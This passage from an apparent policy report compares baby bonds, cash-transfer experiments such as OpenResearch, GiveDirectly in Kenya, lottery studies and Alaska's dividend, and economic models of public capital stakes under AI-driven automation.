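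The choice between the median and the mean matters even more. In *Overcoming Compound Racial Inequity*, a report from the research institute RAND, Welburn, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues calculated how one-off payments would immediately affect American households in 2019. The median white household had about $165,000 more wealth than the median Black household, but the mean gap was $840,000. Paying every Black household about $168,000, or $3 trillion in all, would close the median gap but only a fifth of the mean gap. Closing the mean gap entirely would take $15 trillion.

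The mean gap is so large because most wealth belongs to people well above the middle. White households richer than the white median hold 97% of all white wealth, according to Darity's *Policy Brief on Baby Bonds* (2024). Darity considers the mean the proper measure and writes that the original plan would "not come close" to closing the gap by that measure. A version designed to close the mean gap would cost eight to ten times as much each year. Based on Zewde's $82 billion, that would be roughly $650 billion to $820 billion a year, as much as the Act would cost in a decade.

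The median is the better guide to whether a typical child could afford college or a deposit on a home. The mean is more relevant to automation, because a rising capital share benefits people in proportion to what they own, and the median doesn't reflect the holdings of the richest people, who own most of the capital. In Zewde's results, the bonds nearly equalise the medians but reduce the richest tenth's share of young adults' wealth only from 72.1% to 65.0%. One of Zewde's slides has the heading "Wealth ownership largely unchanged".

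The age at which researchers measure wealth also affects the result. Most people have saved little by 25, so a baby bond can easily be their largest asset. By 65 they have had 40 years of wages, and some have inherited. In the Center for American Progress model, the Black couple receives a grant twice as large as the white couple's, yet at 65 the white couple is still 2.7 times as rich. The think tank chose the later age because an earlier one would favour policies that, like baby bonds, have their largest effects early in life.

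### Do the effects fade?

*The Dynamics of the Racial Wealth Gap* (Aliprantis, Carroll and Young, 2026) simulates a transfer much larger than any baby bond and finds that its effect would also fade. The model follows households over whole lifetimes and many generations as they start work at 20, face unpredictable changes in earnings, retire at 65, and leave money to the next generation. The gap, measured as the percentage by which average Black wealth falls short of average white wealth, starts at about 75%.

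In one simulation, the government taxes white households and pays Black households until the two groups have identical distributions of wealth. Black households continue to earn about 40% less than white households. The wealth gap returns to half its original size after 30 years and to more than 90% within a century.

The main mechanism is that people build wealth by saving from their pay, and those who earn more can save more, even from an equal start. Black workers in the model save a slightly higher percentage of their income than white workers, but the amounts are smaller. If all households saved the same share of their income and earned the same returns, a 40% gap in earnings would eventually produce a 40% gap in wealth, whatever the starting point.

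The real wealth gap is about twice that size. To reproduce it, Aliprantis and colleagues assume that leaving an inheritance is a luxury. A household gets satisfaction u from its consumption c and from the wealth k it will leave behind:

u = c^(1 − γ₁) / (1 − γ₁) + θ × k^(1 − γ₂) / (1 − γ₂)

Here θ sets how much people care about leaving wealth, γ₁ is 2 and γ₂ is 0.62. If consumption and wealth both double, the value of another dollar of consumption falls by three-quarters, but that of another dollar of wealth falls by only about a third. Richer households therefore save more of any extra income, and a 40% earnings gap grows into a 74% wealth gap.

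Equalizing earnings would keep the wealth gap from returning permanently, but the effect is slow. If the earnings gap shrinks by 3% a year after the transfer, the wealth gap still climbs back to 30% after 40 years before it declines. If the earnings gap shrinks by 1% a year, the wealth gap peaks at 49% after a little over a century. The wealth gap returns partly because Black households expect higher pay in the future and so spend more now.

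Estimates of lifetime earnings also support the view that wages matter most. At 3% interest, the earnings gap between Black and white households from age 18 to 60 adds up to $2.5 million. The Act's largest account, $48,500 at 18, would grow to about $168,000 by 60, or 7% of that gap.

How quickly the effect fades depends on several assumptions. Wealth does not affect earnings in the model, so a transfer cannot help anyone get a better degree or start a business. Aliprantis and colleagues defend this choice by citing evidence that wealth has only a weak effect on earnings, including studies of lottery winners, but they accept that a very large transfer might have stronger effects. Inheritances also stay within each racial group, which slows convergence. The richest 1% in the model hold 58% of all wealth, far above the Federal Reserve's estimate of about a third, so the model may give too much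 weight to the very rich. Even without the luxury motive, the gap would reopen, but towards 40% instead of 74%.

The model also includes only one transfer, whereas an actual baby bond programme would give money to every new generation. Each person's advantage might fade by middle age, but younger people would always be receiving new accounts. A permanent programme could therefore keep inequality somewhat lower indefinitely, though by less than the figures for 18- or 25-year-olds suggest.

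### If wages matter less

If the gap reopens because wages are unequal, an endowment's effect should last longer in an economy where people earn little from work. This is an inference from the mechanism Aliprantis and colleagues describe, since they do not study automation.

Suppose two people each start with $100,000. One earns $60,000 a year and the other $36,000. Both save 10% of their pay and spend their investment returns. After 30 years, the first has $280,000 and the second has $208,000, or 26% less. If both wages were 80% lower, the first would have $136,000 and the second about $122,000, or 11% less. With no wages, their wealth would stay equal.

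When wages are high, someone with no inheritance can catch up with people who inherited wealth by working and saving. Without wages, the initial distribution of capital could become close to permanent, so the size of an endowment matters more.

Differences in investment returns would probably matter more too. In the model, halving Black households' returns raises the wealth gap only from 74% to 78% while their earnings remain lower. Once earnings are equal, the same difference in returns keeps the gap at 55% in the long run, and even returns 5% lower leave a gap of 28%. Most of this effect comes from the very rich. Equal earnings are not the same as low earnings, but in both cases wages contribute less to wealth inequality and returns contribute more. High fees and cautious default investments would then cost small owners even more than they did in Britain and Israel.

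The optimistic half of this inference has a serious weakness because the example assumes that the lower earner leaves the $100,000 untouched while making only $7,200 a year after wages fall. Most people in that position would have to sell. Lower wages would slow the return of inequality through saving but could speed it up by forcing people to sell their endowments, unless the endowments paid enough to live on or could not be sold.

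### Flat and progressive endowments

A flat endowment gives every child the same amount, while a progressive one gives more to poorer children. The table compares them for four equal-sized groups of families with invented levels of wealth. Both plans cost an average of $20,000 per child, the figure Hamilton and Darity used when they estimated that baby bonds would cost $60 billion a year. The progressive plan pays $50,000, $20,000, $9,000 and $1,000 per child, from the poorest group to the richest.

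| | Before | After a flat endowment | After a progressive endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | $2,000 | $22,000 | $52,000 |
| Second quarter | $40,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Third quarter | $150,000 | $170,000 | $159,000 |
| Richest quarter | $800,000 | $820,000 | $801,000 |
| Richest quarter's share of wealth | 80.6% | 76.5% | 74.7% |
| Ratio of richest to poorest | 400 | 37 | 15 |
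| Dollar gap between richest and poorest | $798,000 | $798,000 | $749,000 |

The progressive plan helps the poorest children far more, but neither plan does much to reduce wealth at the top. The table also leaves out who pays. If the richest quarter paid the whole cost in tax, the dollar gap would be $718,000 with the flat endowment and $669,000 with the progressive one. The tax narrows the gap by $80,000, and making the endowment progressive narrows it by another $49,000.

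In RAND's calculations for real households, targeted payments also reduce the racial wealth gap more than equal payments of the same total. Of the options open to all races, dividing $500 billion equally among all households would reduce the median gap by 1%, while dividing it among those below a well-chosen wealth limit would reduce it by about 7%. Targeted payments totalling $2.6 trillion could halve the median gap, whereas equal payments totalling $9.6 trillion would reduce it by only 30%. Even $15 trillion would reduce the mean gap by just 11% with equal payments and 25% with targeted ones.

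DYNASIM simulations suggest that progressive payments can reduce inequality between income groups more than they reduce racial inequality. Brookings reports that under the Act, the top fifth of earners would have 5 times the wealth of the bottom fifth, down from 14 times.

However, narrower targeting does not always help. Mitchell and Szapiro tested a version of the Act that stopped yearly payments at 300% of the poverty line instead of 500%. It did not reduce the median racial gap any further, and it lowered the median account for all children from $13,700 to $10,600. Payments that depend on family income can also treat siblings differently, because a family's income and poverty line change as the family grows. Such payments also give parents some reason to hide income, although Darity points out that yearly assessments make this less rewarding than a single assessment at birth.

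The case for targeting is weaker if the purpose is insurance against automation. Family income in childhood does little to predict whose jobs will disappear decades later, and a lawyer's child who got almost nothing from the progressive plan might still lose their livelihood. But that child is much more likely to have family wealth to fall back on.

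## Experiments and natural experiments with cash and windfalls

Simulations of baby bonds rely on assumptions about how young adults will use their money. Experiments with cash and studies of windfalls show what people do with it, but no experiment in a rich country has tested a large universal endowment against a basic income. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. All made regular payments for a limited time, on average $616 a month for about 18 months.

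Two American projects resemble capital endowments in some respects. St Paul, Minnesota, gave 333 low-income families $500 a month for two years and deposited $1,000 in a college savings account for a child, according to the Star Tribune's *Does extra pay help poor families*. Researchers at the University of Michigan are evaluating the project. The Denver Basic Income Project gave homeless people $12,000 over a year, either in equal monthly payments or as $6,500 at the start and $500 a month afterwards. After ten months, a little under half of each group rented or owned a home, as did a similar share of a comparison group that received $50 a month.

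### The OpenResearch study

The best evidence on regular cash payments comes from the OpenResearch study, which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, helped to fund. It enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose household incomes averaged about $29,900. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and $50 a month to the rest. About 96% of participants answered the final survey, a very high rate for this kind of study.

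The larger payment was $12,000 a year, the same as the income from the $300,000 endowment in the earlier example. The study is therefore a rough guide to how young adults on low incomes might respond to that much income from capital, although its participants knew the payments would end after three years.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the payments lowered recipients' participation in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points and their working time by one to two hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar received, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents. Recipients used the extra time mostly for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and they became more interested in starting a business but no more likely to start one.

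According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, recipients in their twenties worked almost two hours less per week and spent more than half of that time on education. The researchers detected no effect on employment among those aged 30 to 40. The extra study has not yet led to a significant increase in degrees.

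Almost none of the money became wealth. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, traced how recipients used the $950 a month they got beyond the control group's payment. About $310 went on extra spending, mainly on food, rent and transport, and $210 made up for lower earnings. Savings rose by about $30 a month, but debts rose by about $60, largely because of car loans. The other 47% is unaccounted for, and was probably mostly spending that the surveys missed.

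The payments reduced household net worth by about $1,000. That estimate is imprecise, but the researchers could rule out a gain of more than $5,700, a sixth of the extra $34,200 that each recipient got over three years. Half of the participants had started with a net worth of roughly zero or less, so they had more urgent uses for the money than investing it. Recipients' well-being improved in the first year, then fell back to the control group's level.

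### Baby's First Years

Baby's First Years tests whether cash in early childhood affects how children develop. Researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line shortly after they gave birth in 2018 and 2019. They randomly assigned 40% of the mothers to receive $333 a month and the rest to receive $20, for 76 months, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry.

Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development*, found no significant differences between the two groups of children at age four in language, self-control and planning, social and emotional problems, or brain activity. Parents who got the larger payment had nevertheless spent more time and money on their children, according to the Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Regular, Monthly Unconditional Cash Gift Increases Families'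 Time and Money on Children* (2025).

By then, these families had received about $15,000 more than the others. The SEED OK team, by contrast, reported that a single $1,000 deposit had slightly improved four-year-olds' social and emotional development. Both findings could be right, because Baby's First Years tested only 891 children at this age and would usually miss an effect that small. But if $15,000 that parents could spend made no detectable difference, any effect of $1,000 they could not touch must have come mainly from a change in their outlook.

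### The latest American pilots

Corinth and Mayhew, of the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, found 30 randomised American trials with published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. In the four largest trials, which had more than half of all the recipients, they lowered it by an average of 3.2 points. The small trials are much less reliable. Half of the 30 had no more than 151 recipients, and the average trial lost 37% of its participants before the end. Large trials can lose many participants too. The biggest, in Los Angeles, lost 55%.

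The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) covers more than 40 pilots and reports that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of them. This count gives a pilot with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,000. The review also includes studies without random assignment, and in these years it is especially hard for such studies to separate the effect of the payments from the recovery in employment after the pandemic. Even in the control group of the OpenResearch study, the share of people in work rose from 59% to 74%, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*.

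A newer trial in Alameda, California, had more encouraging results on saving. The city paid 150 low-income residents $1,000 a month for two years from December 2023. By the end, 35% of recipients had more than $500 in savings, compared with 12% of the control group, according to the City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026). Recipients were also less likely to report going into debt (16% against 27%). But $500 is a small reserve after $24,000 in payments, and the researchers did not follow up long enough to learn whether the savings lasted.

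The effect on work in Alameda is less clear than the city's summary suggests. Recipients were less likely to work full time and more likely to work part time, and they averaged 2.4 fewer hours a week, a difference that could be due to chance. Their household income, including the payments, was about $3,600 a year higher than the control group's, rather than the $12,000 expected if nothing else had changed. Lower earnings, lost benefits or errors in a small survey could explain the shortfall.

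Elsewhere, cash mostly helped people manage their bills and debts. The Jain Family Institute's *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* reports that in Compton, California, recipients' spending and income from other sources both fell, and there were signs that they were paying off debt. The Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* reports that payments in Oakland protected families when pandemic aid ended but did not build long-term savings. Regular cash can therefore make poor households more secure without making them owners of capital.

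### Lump sums and instalments in Kenya

The closest direct comparison of an endowment with a basic income comes from rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly made payments to all adults in 195 villages, and another 100 villages served as a control group. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, randomly assigned each village to one of these plans:

- In 44 villages, every adult receives about $0.75 a day, paid monthly, for 12 years.
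- In 80 villages, every adult received the same monthly payments for two years.
- In 71 villages, every adult received about $500 at the start, in two instalments two months apart.

The researchers surveyed the villages after almost two years. Households in all three groups had received roughly equal amounts by then, but only those in the first group expected another decade of payments. The table gives the changes as percentages of the control villages' averages, calculated from the published results. The figures for savings clubs come from a later phone survey. An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant at the 10% level.

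| Change compared with control villages | Monthly for 12 years | Monthly for 2 years | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of businesses, including farms | +14% | +5%* | +20% |
| Business revenue minus costs | +52% | +27% | +65% |
| Household income, excluding the payments | +20%* | +27% | +51% |
| Hours worked | +2%* | +4%* | +3%* |
| Household savings | +29% | +34% | +32% |
| Payments into savings clubs | +70% | +8%* | +16% |

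People did not work less in any group. Those in the 12-year group moved from wage labour, mostly on farms, to self-employment, often in small shops. The lump sum led to significantly more new businesses than two years of monthly payments worth about the same amount. Most differences between the lump sum and the 12-year payments are too small to be statistically reliable.

Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. A household has wealth w, spends c and receives income y in each period t, and its wealth then changes according to

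w(t + 1) = R(t) × [w(t) − c(t) + y(t)]

Ordinary savings lose value in the model, so R is below 1. If the household pays a fixed cost to start a business, R rises above 1. In the researchers' simulation, a household starts with about $1,400 and the lump sum is worth $3,000 at local prices. When a business costs $2,900, households with the lump sum start one immediately. Those with 12 years of payments save up and start one later. Those with two years of payments never do, because the money would run out soon after they had saved enough. When a business costs half as much, all three groups start one immediately.

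The survey results on savings clubs fit this explanation. Members of these clubs pay into a shared pot and take turns receiving all of it, which turns small payments into a large one. People with 12 years of payments joined these clubs far more than the others did.

The lump sum was also much cheaper. Over 12 years, the monthly payments will come to about $3,300 per adult, more than six times the lump sum. In Michigan Public (2023), the economist Andrew Zeitlin calls the difference "an order of magnitude", which is a little too high. However, the monthly payments reduced symptoms of depression by almost twice as much as the lump sum did, perhaps because people who had already invested the lump sum had nothing left to fall back on.

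The new businesses were also vulnerable. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) reports that recipients lost the extra income from non-farm businesses during the pandemic. Gains from cash can last longer. GiveDirectly says early results from another long-term study in Kenya show recipients spending about 12% more than similar households years later, though the charity has an interest in the result.

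Kenyan households turned much more of the money into wealth than the Americans in the OpenResearch study. They received about $3,000 at local prices and added between $580 and $1,150 in assets other than land. Landowners also thought their land was worth about a fifth more, although they had bought hardly any more of it. Some of that increase came from home improvements, and some may have come from the villages becoming more attractive places to live.

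There are good reasons to doubt that the lump sum's success would carry over to a rich country. In these villages, 85% of households had gone hungry in the year before the study and only 13% had a bank account, so people with good business ideas had no way to pay for them. A few hundred dollars could stock a shop. In the United States, opening a shop costs far more, competitors are larger, and many people can already borrow. The Kenyan money also came from foreign donors and added about 11% to what villagers would otherwise have spent. A national endowment would mostly redistribute money among residents through taxes, so it would not increase local demand as much.

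### Lottery prizes

In rich countries, the best evidence on large lump sums comes from lotteries. Researchers usually compare winners of large and small prizes, since chance determines how much each person wins. But lottery players are not typical, and Vivalt and colleagues point out that they may be richer and more willing to take risks than people a public programme would try to help.

Lottery winners earn less after a large prize, but estimates of the drop vary widely. Corinth and Mayhew report that Golosov and colleagues (2024) found American winners cut their earnings by 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) estimated a reduction of about 11 cents among Massachusetts players. In Sweden, Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize.

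An endowment of $300,000 that pays $12,000 a year would reduce yearly earnings by about $1,300 on the Massachusetts estimate, $3,300 on the Swedish one and $6,200 on the recent American one. The OpenResearch study's figure of 28 cents per dollar would imply a reduction of about $3,400. On all of these estimates, people would keep much of the money as extra income, but they would pay less tax because they earned less.

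Lottery winners spend much of what they receive, and few of them become investors. In Norway, Fagereng, Holm and Natvik (2021) found that even winners who already had money in the bank and won fairly large prizes spent almost half within the year. Those with small prizes and few savings spent everything. The Massachusetts winners received their prizes in yearly instalments and saved about 16%. Briggs and colleagues (2021) found that winning about $150,000 made Swedes who had owned no shares only 12 percentage points more likely to own them. Most people who get cash will not buy shares with it, so a government that wants everyone to own shares would have to invest the money for them.

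Large prizes can also delay financial trouble instead of preventing it. In *The Ticket to Easy Street?*, Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba (2011) compared Florida lottery players who won between $50,000 and $150,000 with players who won less than $10,000. The larger prizes halved the bankruptcy rate in the first two years but increased it by a similar amount over the next three. Tulsa's matched savings similarly led renters to buy homes sooner but had no lasting effect on ownership. But most lottery winners never went bankrupt, so the study mainly concerns a minority whose finances were already weak.

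### The Eastern Band of Cherokee

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina runs the closest U.S. equivalent to a large universal endowment. Since 1996 it has divided half of its casino profits equally among its members. Adults receive cash twice a year. The tribe invests each child's share in a trust and pays it out at 18 if the child has finished high school, or at 21 if not.

Researchers had been following local Cherokee and non-Cherokee children since before the payments began, so Akee and colleagues (2010) could compare how the two groups changed. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of education by age 21 and reduced minor crime at 16 and 17 by 22%. They found no effect on whether parents worked.

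That is about the same amount per year as in Baby's First Years, which found no benefits for four-year-olds. The Cherokee children were older, their families expected the money to continue indefinitely, and the whole community received it. The casino also created jobs, and the rule about finishing high school gave teenagers a strong reason to stay in school. Without a randomly chosen control group, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the cash.

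By the mid-2010s, a young member could receive more than $100,000 from the trust. This is far more than anything in SEED OK or the Trump Accounts and close to what supporters of large endowments want. There is little systematic evidence on how recipients used the money, only stories of some buying cars and others paying for college or a house. Bruckner, Brown and Margerison-Zilko (2011) found more accidental deaths among the Cherokee in months with large casino payments, which suggests that big payments can encourage risky behaviour.

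The tribe has since split the payment into $25,000 at 18, $25,000 at 21 and the rest at 25. It also expects young people to take a course in managing money. These changes suggest that its leaders thought a single payment at 18 was too much too early. Paying in stages limits the damage from one bad decision, but it delays the full sum for someone who could use it well at 18.

### Alaska's dividend

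Alaska has paid its residents an equal yearly dividend since 1982. A 1976 constitutional amendment requires the state to put at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals into the Permanent Fund, which invests in shares, bonds, property and other assets. The state can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Adults and children qualify for the dividend after living in Alaska for a full calendar year, if they intend to stay, and must apply every year. They don't own a share of the fund that they can sell or keep if they move away. Some proposals for public AI funds use the Permanent Fund as a model.

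State law still contains a formula for the dividend D:

D = 0.5 × 0.21 × (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃ + Y₄ + Y₅) / N

The Ys are the fund's net income in each of the last five years, and N is the number of recipients. The formula pays out slightly more than half of an average year's income. If the fund earned $3 billion every year and 600,000 people qualified, each would receive about $2,600. Averaging over five years keeps one bad year in the markets from wiping out the payment.

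Alaska's dividend has had little effect on employment. Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had similar employment patterns before 1982. The share of people in work did not change, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason employment did not fall is that residents spend their dividends locally, which creates jobs. Feinberg and Kuehn (2018), as summarised by Corinth and Mayhew, found larger effects. In Feinberg and Kuehn's highest estimates, a 10% rise in income reduced work by 1.4% to 1.8%. Since the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, neither study can show how people would respond to a payment large enough to live on.

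Alaska's dividend reduces poverty. Researchers at the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that it kept between 15,000 and 25,000 people above the poverty line each year, or 2% to 3% of the state's population. An equal payment per person makes the most difference to large families on low incomes, particularly in remote villages, where there are few jobs and prices are high.

Politicians have been cutting the dividend since 2016. Oil prices had collapsed, and Alaska had a large deficit and no state income tax or sales tax. Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for that year's dividend, reducing it from about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the formula did not guarantee the payment. The legislature has to approve the money each year, as it does for schools or roads, and the governor can veto it. Since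 2018, the state has also used the fund's earnings for ordinary government spending.

Dividends have varied with politics and oil revenue ever since. They rose to $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high, and fell to $1,000 in 2025, the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation. Under the formula, they would have been about $3,800 in 2025. The fund was worth more than $80 billion that year, or about $110,000 for every Alaskan. The state planned to take out roughly 5% of its value, over $5,000 per person, but paid less than a fifth of this as dividends.

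Residents still benefit from the rest, which pays for public services and keeps taxes low. But the cuts take a larger share of income from poorer families. A cut of $1,000 per person costs a family of four $4,000 whether it earns $30,000 or $300,000, whereas an income tax would take more from the richer family. Alaska's constitution has protected the fund's principal for half a century by forbidding the state to spend it. The dividend has no such protection, and the state cut it when it needed the money, even though almost every voter receives it.

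### The studies compared

| Study | Size | Form | Duration | Effect on work | Lasting effect on wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month; 1,000 recipients | Regular cash | 3 years | Participation down 4.1 points; 1 to 2 fewer hours a week | No gain detected |
| Baby's First Years | $333 a month; about 400 mothers | Regular cash | 76 months | None detected among mothers | Unknown |
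| Alameda, California | $1,000 a month; 150 recipients | Regular cash | 2 years | Less full-time and more part-time work; no clear change in hours | More people with small savings at the end; later effects unknown |
| Kenya, long-term payments | $0.75 a day; all adults in 44 villages | Regular cash | 12 years | No fall in hours; more self-employment | More assets after 2 years |
| Kenya, short-term payments | $0.75 a day; all adults in 80 villages | Regular cash | 2 years | No fall in hours | More assets after 2 years, but few new businesses |
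| Kenya, lump sum | About $500; all adults in 71 villages | Lump sum | Paid once | No fall in hours | More assets and businesses after 2 years |
| American lottery winners | Varies by prize | Windfall | Usually paid once | Earnings down 52 cents per dollar of unearned income in the latest study | Bankruptcies delayed but not prevented in Florida |
| Swedish lottery winners | Varies by prize | Windfall | Usually paid once | Yearly earnings down by about 1.1% of the prize | Modest rise in share ownership |
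| Eastern Band of Cherokee | About $4,000 a year in the main study; later over $100,000 from the trust | Regular cash for adults; trust for children | Since 1996 | None detected among parents | Unknown |
| Alaska | $1,000 to $3,284 a year since 2016, with one payment just below $1,000; most residents | Yearly dividend from a public fund | Since 1982 | Little or no change in employment; more part-time work | Public fund of over $80 billion; effect on private wealth unclear |

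## Economic models of shared capital under automation

Cash experiments and lotteries take place in economies where most people can still earn a wage. To study how endowments or a basic income would work if that changed, economists have to build models. The results depend heavily on a few assumptions about machines, workers and taxes, and they are not forecasts.

### How automation raises the capital share

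The simplest model of production is the Cobb–Douglas function, which Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, use to study taxes. Output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings and computers), labour L and the general level of technology A:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

If firms compete, and pay for labour and capital according to what a little more of each would add to output, capital's share of income is α. Workers divide the rest, so the wage w is

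w = (1 − α) × Y / L

When machines take over tasks that people used to do, the capital share, α, rises. Output per worker, Y / L, usually rises too, so the wage can go up or down. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and the capital share is 40%, which gives a wage of $60,000. If automation raises the capital share to 60%, output per worker must grow by more than half before wages rise. If output per worker doubles, workers are better off than before but much further behind the owners, because the wage rises by a third, to $80,000, while capital income per worker triples, from $40,000 to $120,000.

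Cheaper capital can also raise wages because it leads firms to install more machines per worker. With α at 40%, doubling the capital per worker raises the wage by about 32% and lowers the return on each unit of capital by about 34%.

In this model the capital share stays at α however many machines firms install, so a change in the share has to come from outside the model. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, go a step further by separating physical capital from the thinking that directs it. Production needs both, and neither can fully replace the other. The thinking, S, combines human work H and AI software M:

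S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)M^ω]^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight on human work, and ω measures how easily software can replace people. If ω is negative, AI is a tool, and more software is worth little without people to use it. People become the scarce input as software improves and keep a stable share of income. If ω is positive, software can do everything people do, and labour's share falls towards zero. Wages could still rise in dollars, but only if output grew faster than labour's share shrank.

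In the intermediate case, AI can do some essential tasks but not others. Suppose medical treatment requires a diagnosis and nursing care, and AI makes diagnosis almost free. Nursing then accounts for most of the cost of treatment, and nurses can command a larger share of what patients pay. Spending shifts towards whatever machines cannot make cheaper, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Growiec and colleagues find that labour's share eventually stabilises in this case too, after a period in which AI's owners may gain a lot.

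Cheap capital raises the wages of people who work with machines, but it limits the wages of people whom machines can replace. If software can do a bookkeeper's job for $5 an hour, no firm will pay a bookkeeper $30. Those who lose their jobs will compete for the remaining human tasks, which may hold down wages for those tasks for years.

The long-run result therefore depends mainly on whether production will always need people for something essential. Nobody knows whether it will, and current data on the capital share can't settle the question, because labour's share could fall for a while in any of the three cases.

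### A public stake and an equal tax

Suppose all firms together pay their shareholders D a year, and a person i owns a fraction k of all the shares. The government takes a fraction s of every firm's shares, without paying for them, and divides the income equally among N people. Person i's income from capital becomes

(1 − s) × k × D + s × D / N

Suppose instead that the government leaves share ownership unchanged, taxes all payouts at the rate s, and divides the revenue equally. Person i keeps (1 − s) × k × D after tax and receives s × D / N from the government, the same amounts as before. If payouts were $2 trillion a year and s were 10%, each of 340 million people would get about $590 a year under either policy.

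Existing owners also lose the same amount whether they pay the tax or give up shares. If investors require a return r and expect payouts of D forever, the firms are worth D / r. A permanent tax at rate s on those payouts lowers that to (1 − s) × D / r, which is also what the owners would have left after giving up a fraction s of their shares. In Growiec and colleagues' model, a capital tax that funds a UBI likewise gives people the same after-tax incomes as UBC, although under the tax a few people still own the capital.

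A public stake in firms is equivalent to a tax only if both apply on the same terms. A tax automatically covers firms founded later, but a stake in today's firms brings in nothing from them. The two can also affect investment differently. A permanent tax lowers the return on every future project, while a single levy on existing shares doesn't discourage new investment if investors believe it won't be repeated. Korinek and Lockwood point out that investors have good reason to doubt this, because a government that has taken shares once may do so again.

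A stake and a tax also differ in how much control they give citizens over capital. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals on this measure. UBI gives citizens the least control, since they can influence firms only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate. A public fund adds the votes that come with its shares. UBC gives those votes to citizens directly, unless the shares are non-voting.

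Alaska's dividend cuts and Britain's untouched children's accounts suggest that capital endowments are also more legally secure than cash payments. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to evade the tax that funds UBI and lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits, while UBC grows with the capital stock without further legislation. Trammell and Ho think pessimism about cash can go too far, because almost every rich country already pays large sums to elderly and disabled people whose labour employers do not value highly.

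Ownership also works better than taxation across borders. If a firm moves its headquarters and profits abroad, its home country may lose the tax, but shareholders still receive their dividends. A country can also buy shares in foreign firms it cannot tax.

Finally, the policies can spread risk differently. A stake pays little when profits are low, and so does a UBI that simply distributes the revenue from a tax on profits. But a government can instead promise a fixed UBI and cover any shortfall with other taxes or borrowing, in which case taxpayers bear the risk.

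### Bought shares and given shares

How much the public gains from its stake depends on whether it pays for it, because share prices already reflect the profits that investors expect. Suppose a share in an AI company will be worth $180 if AI replaces much human work and $20 if the technology disappoints, and investors consider the two outcomes equally likely. Ignoring interest and any reward for risk, the share costs $100 today. A government that borrows $100 to buy one gains $80 in the first case and loses $80 in the second, so on average it gains nothing.

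The government comes out ahead on average only if investors are too pessimistic. If the real chance of success is 70%, the share is worth $132 on average, a gain of $32 for the government. But there is no particular reason to expect officials to predict AI profits better than investors do. Shares have historically returned more than governments pay to borrow. A fund could collect that difference, but much of it is a reward for risk that taxpayers would bear.

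If a company donates a share worth $100, or the government takes it, the public gains $100 on average and the existing owners lose $100. The size of the transfer depends on the size of the stake. Fortune (2026) cites industry estimates of 1% to 5% for one plan based on voluntary donations, whereas Schena (2026) discusses a compulsory transfer of half of AI companies' stock. A government could also tax the rich and buy shares at the market price. The public would still gain, but from the tax rather than the share purchase, and the government could have paid out the same money as cash.

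### Ownership as insurance for workers

Even shares bought at a fair price can be worth having as insurance against falling wages. For example, a worker might earn $60,000 in a given year if AI disappoints but only $20,000 if it replaces much human work. The table shows the worker's total income for that year, including the value of the shares, assuming the same share prices and equal odds. In the second row, the worker borrows $20,000 to buy the shares and repays it at the end.

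| | AI replaces much work | AI disappoints | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shares | $20,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| $20,000 of shares, bought | $36,000 | $44,000 | $40,000 |
| $20,000 of shares, given | $56,000 | $64,000 | $60,000 |

In both cases the shares cut the difference between the good and bad outcomes from $40,000 to $8,000, but only the gift makes the worker richer on average. Korinek and Lockwood recommend public funds and UBC partly as insurance of this kind, and suggest setting them up before AI has displaced many workers. The payments adjust automatically, so the government does not have to predict whether or when AI will transform the economy.

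But if many people want this insurance, its price goes up. At $110 a share instead of $100, the worker in the second row would end up with $34,000 or $42,000. The average falls by $2,000 to $38,000, and that $2,000 is in effect an insurance premium.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how large the premium could be. AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. In the model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. If the chance of this is 1% a year, shares in AI companies cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times. If the chance is 0.5% a year, they cost 15.5 and 11.1 times their dividends. Chen warns that a separate result, about when households would try to block AI development, is incorrect as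 written, but these prices do not depend on it.

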